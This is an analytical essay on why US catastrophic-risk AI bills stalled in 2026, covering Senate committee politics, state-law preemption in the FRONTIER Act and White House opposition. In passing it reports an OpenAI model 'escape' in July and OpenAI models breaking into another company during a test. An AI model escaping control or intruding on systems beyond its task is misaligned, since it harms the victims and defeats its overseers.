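In 2026 Cruz worked on a catastrophic-risk bill with Klobuchar and John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, which is the best evidence against a simple veto. No text had been published by mid-September, so the bill's terms come from Senate aides and others who spoke to Reuters. In Stan's summary, developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most capable models, which Reuters took to mean those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the Commerce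 Secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

If those terms had survived, the draft would have been stricter in one important respect than S. 2938, which gives officials no power to refuse a release. It would be strange for Cruz to block S. 2938 as too heavy-handed while negotiating a draft that would let officials block models. But the negotiators had not settled how strong that power would be, so Cruz may never have accepted more than a weak version.

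He also stood to gain from the draft because it would have overridden state AI laws, which he had wanted to do since at least 2025. His participation therefore doesn't show that he had come to support regulation for its own sake. He wrote on X that he was working with the other two on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. S. 2938 is broader, as it also covers loss of control and "scheming".

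The draft built on an older bill, aides said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thune and Klobuchar had introduced that bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), in the previous Congress with two more senators from each party, as Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) shows. It would have set up a certification regime for AI. It also went to the Commerce Committee, which approved it under its chair at the time, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state.

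S. 3312 stalled in 2024 even though Cantwell, who then chaired the committee, wanted AI bills to move. She later said that seven AI bills had left her committee and "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. They included S. 3312 and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cruz had tried to rewrite. A markup for S. 2938 would have removed one of several obstacles, and the bill may well have stalled after leaving committee too.

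### Why the talks stopped

The three senators came close to an agreement more than once. At one point they were almost ready to propose a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl report that the news service Newsquawk relayed. Anthropic wanted to require companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions.

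Duball reported that Cruz was considering July 29, 2026 for an AI markup, but Cruz cancelled the meeting planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. This is the clearest case in which the chairman's own decision delayed the draft. But nobody had published a bill for the committee to vote on, and Cruz had never said which bills would be on the agenda. The next day Klobuchar still expected to advance a bill with Thune "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

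*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), people close to the talks said the main motivation for the bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. But Klobuchar had already promised the bill in July, and Coxon did not resign until September, so his warning can at most have sped up the work.

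The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Senate Republicans stressed the industry's role. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for example, told Roll Call that companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then write some of their rules into law. The answer would determine how effective the rest of the draft could be, because a Secretary who can block unsafe models but sees only the developer's own test results will rarely have grounds to block one. Government testers would need staff and access to the models, but they could find dangers that the developer had missed or chosen not to report.

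Cantwell, by then the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations, although she had given feedback earlier. She opposed a light-touch bill and was wary of overriding state laws. In a Senate speech on September 15, she called for strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards". She had posted her concerns on X a few days earlier, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, saw the differences over how far to go as a sign of trouble ahead. Klobuchar could agree to a text, but she could not promise that the committee's other Democrats would vote for it, or even attend. On October 7, Cantwell released her own framework, which gave the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

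By then the talks had stalled. On September 29, exactly a year after Hawley introduced S. 2938, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement, which meant that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. Klobuchar had not changed her public condition about government testing for a deal.

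Cruz's account is fairly credible, although it suits him to present the delay as a shared failure. If he had been refusing to schedule a finished bill, Klobuchar would have had good reason to contradict him. Cruz and Thune were also negotiating the text themselves. If they and Klobuchar had agreed on it, Cruz could have scheduled the markup as committee chair, and Thune could have found floor time as majority leader. The draft failed before markup because the negotiators could not agree on what it should contain.

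Thune was not pushing as hard as he could, though. On September 15 he called the bill "the right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a solution to reach a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for his own bill, which would leave companies in control of the kill switch.

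The talks may also have hurt S. 2938 because the chairman and the majority leader, while writing their own bill, had little reason to spend committee time on a competing one. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have reached the same conclusion. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in mid-September they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on S. 2938. Hawley also chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the subcommittee's plans to investigate the July escape. That position let him question the company, but not move a bill that belonged to Cruz's committee.

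### Too many committees?

Another possible explanation is the committee system as a whole. AI touches so many subjects that no committee is clearly in charge, and chairs may protect their jurisdiction from one another. The four introduced bills are split among four committees: Senate Commerce, Senate Labor, House Energy and Commerce, and House Homeland Security. The House Science Committee also has a claim to jurisdiction because it handles research and technical standards.

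The House also refers some bills to more than one committee. It sent the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act to Energy and Commerce and to Oversight, and the GUARDRAILS Act, another AI bill, to Energy and Commerce and to Judiciary. This means a second chair can delay the bill. The Senate sent its version of the GUARDRAILS Act only to Commerce.

One proposed remedy is a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress and later led the FRONTIER Act, pushed for one in the House in February 2025. He said in Axios' *What we're hearing Obernolte on AI approps and more* (2025) that the existing committees pushed back because they feared he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away". He denied wanting to, but the House did not create the committee.

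In December 2025 House Democrats set up a commission of their own, with Ted Lieu as one of three co-chairs. They avoided a similar fight by giving ex officio seats to Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, as Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported. The two had little to lose, because a one-party commission has no formal power over legislation.

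The idea of a select committee spread in September 2026. In a letter published by his office, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan committee that would hold hearings on national security and examine AI's effects on workers, children, elections and infrastructure. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar call on September 29, the day of the standstill (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, wanted a select committee with subpoena power if their party won the chamber. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to it. LaCasse noted that the two could have trouble winning over Democrats who already sat on committees with a role in AI.

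The question became more pressing after the election, when those Democrats were about to gain real power. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised it in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the contest for majority leader. He wrote that a select committee "could complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), wording that would reassure future chairs. The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how best to regulate AI quickly in the new Congress. Later that month, Gallego repeated his proposal as a way to speed up technology legislation, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026).

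The turf dispute began in the House in early 2025, and both chambers were discussing select committees again by September 2026, before the election. It seems to have delayed a new committee, not the bills. S. 2938 was clearly referred to one committee, and no other chair is known to have contested it. FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act were only a few months old, and neither got far enough for a second chair to hold it up.

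A select committee might not have helped them much anyway. Gallego's plan was mostly for hearings and study. Unless the Senate also gave the new panel authority to report legislation, a bill like S. 2938 would still have needed Cruz to hold a markup. The panel would have provided members and staff who knew the subject and had a reason to keep pressing it. But Luján and Hickenlooper had both cosponsored S. 3312, and knew from experience that a bill could clear the relevant committee and still not become law.

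### The bills outside Cruz's reach

The case that Cruz blocked a bill is strongest for S. 2938. He controlled its only path through committee, had opposed similar measures, and gave it no hearing. A different chairman might have at least held a hearing, which takes little effort and commits nobody. Cruz's influence over the other bills was indirect at best.

It is hard to blame Cruz for the whistleblower bill's lack of progress, because it was before the Labor Committee, where he had no say over the agenda. The bill did not get a markup there, even though it is the mildest of the four and had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It had been waiting since May 2025, longer than any of the others, and its lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

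Cruz could have affected the House bills only if their sponsors or House leaders gave up on them because they expected him to block them in the Senate. That seems unlikely for FRONTIER, because Cruz favored overriding state rules for AI developers, as the bill would have done, and by September he was negotiating a bill on the same subject. Lieu and Moran had more reason to worry about their Kill Switch Act, which included no such override.

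The House had its own reasons for delay. By Duball's count, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year on July 21, two days before members introduced both bills. The Energy and Commerce Committee was also slow with bills unrelated to catastrophic risk, including a House Republican data privacy bill that had stalled there with no timetable.

Even after a quick markup, the bills would have depended on Speaker Mike Johnson, whose leadership team controls the House floor. On September 15 Johnson said AI companies "can self-police" and called the industry's fears of human extinction overstated. Some House Democrats asked him that week to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). A House committee chair would have had to take up FRONTIER, and Johnson would have had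 to schedule a vote, before the bill could reach the Senate Commerce Committee.

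## Did the dispute over state AI laws split the bills' supporters?

Republican leaders had sought since 2025 to preempt state AI laws, and FRONTIER was the only one of the four introduced bills that would do so. In exchange, developers would take on federal safety duties. Members of Congress kept returning to this bargain because Republican supporters mostly wanted one set of rules for the whole country and accepted safety duties to get it, while Democratic supporters mostly wanted the duties and accepted preemption in return.

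Democrats would be giving up existing state laws in return for federal rules that the Trump administration had yet to write and would then enforce. That made a trade hard even if each side cared most about what the other was offering. Each new state law also gave companies more to gain from preemption and Democrats more to lose. States were increasingly regulating AI in June 2026, six months after Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

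### Preemption with nothing in return

The first preemption attempts included no federal safety standard. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate took up the bill under reconciliation, so its version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

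That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn objected that Congress should not block state protections before passing federal ones. The vote is good evidence that preemption alone could not pass, but weak evidence of how senators would have voted on preemption combined with a serious federal standard.

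In November 2025 Republicans tried again, circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes Trump's declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. House Republican leaders considered putting the language in the annual defense bill, but the version Congress passed in December did not include it. If the President and the House leadership could not get a disputed AI provision into a must-pass bill, the sponsors of a safety bill had little reason to expect that passing theirs would be easier.

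Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with AI laws deemed "onerous" could no longer receive part of a federal broadband program's money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the President has no authority to eliminate state laws. He was right that the order displaces no state law by itself. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress had not passed an AI safety statute that a state law could conflict with.

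Federal pressure on states may have worked in other ways. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The White House also directly pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC argued that the commission had no power to preempt state law either.

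The executive order had also called for a legislative recommendation. The White House published it on March 20, 2026, asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would still control zoning and their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

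Republicans disagreed on how far to preempt state AI laws. Blackburn had written her own broad AI bill, which the law firm Reed Smith interpreted as a federal floor that left room for stronger state protections (*Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*). On catastrophic risk, however, her bill also preempted state duties in exchange for federal ones (Office of Marsha Blackburn, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*).

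Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three federal branches involved. By late November, neither the order nor the recommendation had led to a statute.

### What FRONTIER would have displaced

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed such a compromise in their June draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the time limit would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue".

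The office sorted the affected state laws into two groups. The draft would "federalize" the main frontier safety laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) by turning their requirements into national standards that state attorneys general could help enforce. It would simply preempt others, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and the part of California's SB 942 that requires larger AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video.

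By the time the two introduced FRONTIER in July, they had narrowed the clause to disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. California's training-data and watermarking laws would probably survive, because neither is about catastrophic risk. The bill also preserves general laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules. It does not mention liability for harm or a duty to be able to shut a model down, so states could probably still legislate on both.

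The sponsors narrowed FRONTIER's preemption in July but also made it permanent by removing the three-year limit. In September, Roll Call still described it as lasting three years, which was true only of the June draft.

The clause's wording leaves some doubt about how narrow it is. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. The existing laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive if "new" means later than FRONTIER, but not if it means additional to a developer's federal duties. The sponsors evidently intended the second reading, because the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names those three laws as the clause's targets.

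The incident-reporting provision is also broader than the others. The disclosure and audit provisions are tied to the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves only frontier models. The reporting provision covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the clause defines a developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. Read literally, it could stop a state from requiring the maker of a small medical model to report dangerous errors, even though FRONTIER would not require that company to report anything.

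### Who objected, and who came round

Other House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Haworth told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft gave away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing in return. This was unfair, because the draft contained substantial duties for frontier developers and left general civil rights law alone. But few of the new federal duties addressed harms other than catastrophes, so the complaint was fair from someone who cared mainly about those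 other harms.

The narrower July preemption clause won over several critics. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who had judged the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption, called FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He still thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift" (Office of Lori Trahan, *What They're Saying*). The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its preemption was too broad, but endorsed FRONTIER once the sponsors limited preemption to the risks the bill itself addresses (Office of Lori Trahan, *ICYMI*). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, another advocacy group, called the new version "meaningfully better". Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, so they probably overstate the enthusiasm, but Bullock and Public Knowledge did both change their positions after the sponsors narrowed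 the preemption they had objected to.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, welcomed the improvements but still had objections. He said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would start immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to set up. He also objected to the lack of an expiry date and warned that courts might apply the preemption clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

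Another weakness is that nothing in FRONTIER makes preemption depend on the federal duties meant to replace state law. Parshall noted in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) that if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, states might still be unable to pass their own. Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy and otherwise liked the bill, thought one added sentence could fix this.

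The other remaining problems also had simple remedies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, suggested keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The sponsors could also have confined the reporting provision to frontier models. Neither change would have denied companies a uniform national rule in the long run. Restoring the three-year limit would have been a bigger concession, because states could have legislated again after three years.

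### One national rulebook, or the only binding rules

One argument for preemption is that the strictest large state can otherwise set the rules for everyone, including people in Texas who have no vote in California. This is because developers train a model once and offer it nationwide, and making a separate version for each state would be impractical. Another argument is that differing definitions, deadlines and audit requirements cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. The federal government also has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise needed to judge some catastrophic risks, and state regulators mostly lack both.

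Some Democrats also supported this argument. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored FRONTIER, preferred "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" to separate rules in fifty states, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Jay Obernolte. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors of the bill from each party.

The burden argument is strongest for rules like California's training-data law, which applies to startups and open-source developers as well as to large companies. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, which mainly affect a handful of the richest AI companies and are similar enough that Trahan's office could treat them as models for one federal standard. A company facing two deadlines for the same report can usually meet both by following the shorter one. States could still create real conflicts, for instance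 by demanding incompatible audits, but the prospect of future conflicts is a better argument for preemption than the burden of the laws that existed in 2026.

Opponents answered that a weak federal ceiling would remove the only binding safeguards, since several states had passed safety rules for frontier developers and Congress had not. Under FRONTIER, state requirements to publish and follow a safety framework would lapse on enactment, and the federal requirement would begin a year later. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not strengthen them. That would require another act of Congress, which had taken years to produce the first. With state laws in place, one legislature can more easily correct another's mistake.

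State attorneys general would share in enforcing FRONTIER's federal rules, so the rules could still have force under a passive Justice Department. But shared enforcement wouldn't help if the rules themselves were weak. If an Under Secretary of Commerce issued minimum requirements that any vague safety framework could meet, state attorneys general could sue a company for ignoring its framework but not for writing a poor one. Preemption is therefore a much better trade for safety if the statute itself contains strong requirements than if it leaves them to later regulations.

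Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, took roughly this position. Roll Call reported that she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, so she might accept preemption with a strong standard.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, 2026, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. She promised to release the full text later, according to her release in Targeted News Service. The summary calls for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal bill but keep those that protect people more, as Broadband Breakfast explained.

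The revision would let states set stricter rules, which answers most of the objections from safety advocates. States could still respond to new dangers, and an inadequate federal rule would do less damage. But the revision also takes away most of what companies would have gained. Developers would have to follow the federal rules plus any stricter rules in each state, so they would still face a patchwork of the state laws they most wanted to escape. Obernolte did not formally sponsor the revision, possibly because it dropped the national uniformity that Republicans had been offered in exchange for safety duties, though he may have had other reasons.

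A floor would also need a test for which law is "more protective", which could be hard to apply. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone, while the federal rule might allow 72 hours but also cover near misses. A court would have to choose between the two laws as a whole or compare them provision by provision.

Trahan's timing suggests that she was writing for the next Congress, when Democrats would control the House agenda but still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) saw this need as a reason to expect lighter rules. Celeste Maloy supported the SAFE AI Act, which also sets a floor, so at least one House Republican could accept this approach, but a veto override would take dozens more.

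### Did preemption cost the bills their votes?

Preemption clearly divided people who wanted federal AI safety rules, but there is little sign that any of the bills would otherwise have had enough support to pass. FRONTIER had six sponsors and never reached a committee vote. Passing it under suspension of the rules would have taken 290 votes if every member of the House voted. Roll Call reported in September that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Some Democrats disliked FRONTIER's preemption clause, but that month Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, which he probably wouldn't have done if most of his members considered the clause unacceptable.

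The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, has no preemption clause, so state laws would have stayed in force unless one directly conflicted with the federal testing program. The bill stalled anyway, with one cosponsor on the Senate Commerce Committee. The whistleblower and Kill Switch bills would not have preempted state law either, and they also stayed in committee.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. A bill without preemption avoids the Democratic objection but also gives Republicans and companies less reason to support it. The dispute could therefore have reduced support for both kinds of bill, among Democrats for FRONTIER and among Republicans for S. 2938. But no senator is known to have refused to support S. 2938 because it did not preempt state laws, and the bill had other problems in Cruz's committee.

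The Senate talks are better evidence because a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating over a draft that included preemption. She kept working on it through the summer of 2026, and Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Cantwell's objection could have lost the draft Democratic votes later, but the talks stalled before there was a text to vote on.

Preemption probably lost FRONTIER some early support and added several weeks of redrafting, and by November its two lead sponsors no longer had a common text. But it doesn't appear to have stopped a bill that was otherwise ready to pass. A harder problem, which better drafting of the preemption clause could not have solved, was how strict the federal standard should be. Cantwell and many safety advocates could consider preemption only with strong federal rules, while the White House was skeptical of putting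 strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

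## How much did White House opposition matter?

None of the catastrophic-risk bills reached President Trump, so he never had to veto one. If his opposition stopped them, it did so earlier, by influencing which bills congressional leaders scheduled and which members thought worth pursuing. His administration's position was less settled than his public statements suggest. It rejected binding safety rules for AI developers throughout 2025 and 2026, but it also set up a voluntary testing program, restricted two companies' models on security grounds, and outlined a new regulator in the summer of 2026.

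### Testing without compulsion

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Biden's order had required AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for cutting burdensome rules, but it also recommended that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. So the administration accepted government testing early on, as long as companies could decline it.

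Trump almost issued an AI security order in May 2026. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order and found allies on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff, while OpenAI supported it. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

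The draft Trump rejected in May would have created only a voluntary review. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs, but Tech Policy Press reported that both the May draft and the final version ruled out mandatory approval. Trump would not sign even a voluntary scheme in May, so he was unlikely to sign S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would make federal testing compulsory.

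He signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to do two things:

- Develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
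- Design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order also states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. Its opening section justifies this approach on the grounds that America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and that agencies should deal with new security problems by working with companies. This is a reasonable argument against slow or costly rules, but it doesn't explain what the government should do if a company refuses to cooperate.

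In practice, the administration made AI companies restrict their models when it was worried enough. In mid-June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that made it withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described this as a system of "soft compliance", because a company could not refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

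The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials went through it with more than ten companies on August 4. The framework covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The White House still had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

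### The regulator Trump dropped

In July 2026 the administration seemed to be moving toward stronger regulation. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices brokerage firms under government supervision. The Treasury and the White House science office drafted an outline. That month, CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

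In August, Sacks, Zuckerberg and other technology executives phoned Trump to object to a plan that officials were drafting, and the work stopped, according to a WIRED account relayed in 凤凰网's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026). WIRED's sources said the White House had not seriously considered any new proposal since. The plan Trump dropped was fairly mild. According to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, officials were choosing between a FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, and the AI industry would have run either one.

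The White House had also not decided whether to support independent auditors, a central part of the FRONTIER Act. Supporters of rapid AI development feared regulatory capture, in which the largest AI companies gain influence over the body that oversees them. That is a fair objection to FRONTIER, which lets a developer choose its own verifier, but a weaker one to S. 2938, under which federal employees would do the testing. The objection also applies to the administration's own framework, which officials discussed privately with the companies it was meant to test.

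The reversals affected the sponsors' prospects. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER on July 23, officials were working on plans for a regulator, so they could reasonably hope that Trump would accept a bipartisan bill. By mid-September they had much less reason to expect his support.

### The "hoax" posts

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Two days later, in a series of posts on his social network, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and asked why an industry's leaders would call for regulation that could bankrupt them.

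Sacks had already told Trump's supporters that warnings about AI were the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Basu considered the posts a sharp escalation of a position Trump had long held.

In one of the posts, Trump argued against legislation on the grounds that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He was right that officials could act without a new law, as they had shown in June. But export controls help only if officials know that a model is dangerous, and no federal law required companies to let officials test their models or to report that a model had escaped.

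Criminal law is even less useful against loss of control. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization. OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test in July, and prosecutors would have struggled to find a person who had intended the break-in.

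The posts may have discouraged Republicans from supporting a bill, but their effect on the Senate talks is unclear. The talks stalled about two weeks later, which is consistent with Trump having scared Republicans off. However, the negotiators' main dispute was over who would test the models, and John Thune still backed the draft the day after the posts. On September 29 Ted Cruz said he was still working on it and shared the concerns about safety, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

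### How a president can stop a bill without a veto

A president influences an early-stage bill mainly through party leaders, who can keep it off the schedule. Speaker Mike Johnson did this with AI legislation in September. He signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after Election Day, Solender reported. On September 29, after lunch with Trump and technology executives, Johnson promised outside the White House that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he didn't commit to any bill.

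On September 13, the day before the "hoax" posts, Johnson said on CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He seems to have already shared Trump's view, so his public alignment with Trump doesn't show that Trump told him to hold the bills back. The two House bills were also still in committee, so Johnson's refusal was not the first obstacle they faced.

But Johnson would have found it difficult to refuse a president who wanted a bill. With Trump's support, FRONTIER would probably have received at least a committee vote. The lack of Trump's endorsement, the only one that could have changed Johnson's mind, may therefore have mattered more than any active effort by the White House to block the bill.

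The prospect of a veto can also make a bill seem like wasted effort. If all 100 senators voted and every non-Republican supported a bill, it would need 13 Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and 20 to override a veto. Cruz's test for a markup was whether a bill had a real chance of becoming law, and a bill that Trump was likely to veto would fail it. In November, just after Democrats had won both chambers, Londono still described the administration as wanting a light-touch approach.

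White House opposition is a plausible reason the bills stalled, but it leaves little direct evidence. The White House usually objects formally through a Statement of Administration Policy, which it tends to publish when a bill is about to reach the floor. None of these bills got that far, so it had little occasion to issue one. Cruz blamed the delay in the Senate on the lack of agreement between the parties, not on Trump. That is weak evidence against the explanation, since a Republican chairman would be unlikely to blame his own president in public.

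Republicans may also have feared that Trump would support a challenger in their next primary. In June 2025 Trump threatened to back a challenger to Thom Tillis of North Carolina because Tillis opposed the budget bill. Tillis announced the next day that he would not run again, which left him unusually free to disagree with Trump on AI.

The timing of the House proposals slightly supports this explanation. Obernolte released his draft on June 4, two days after California's primary, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act months after the Texas primary. But Scott Franklin backed FRONTIER in July, before Florida's August primary. The dates could easily be a coincidence, since drafting takes months and the OpenAI escape also affected the timing.

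Another reason to doubt that primaries explain much is that a Republican who supported AI regulation could expect some sympathy from Trump's own voters. Much of his political movement favored regulating AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon appeared alongside Trahan and Senator Bernie Sanders at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September. A challenger with Trump's endorsement could still be dangerous, but opposition to AI safety rules was not an obvious campaign theme.

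### Republicans who disagreed with Trump

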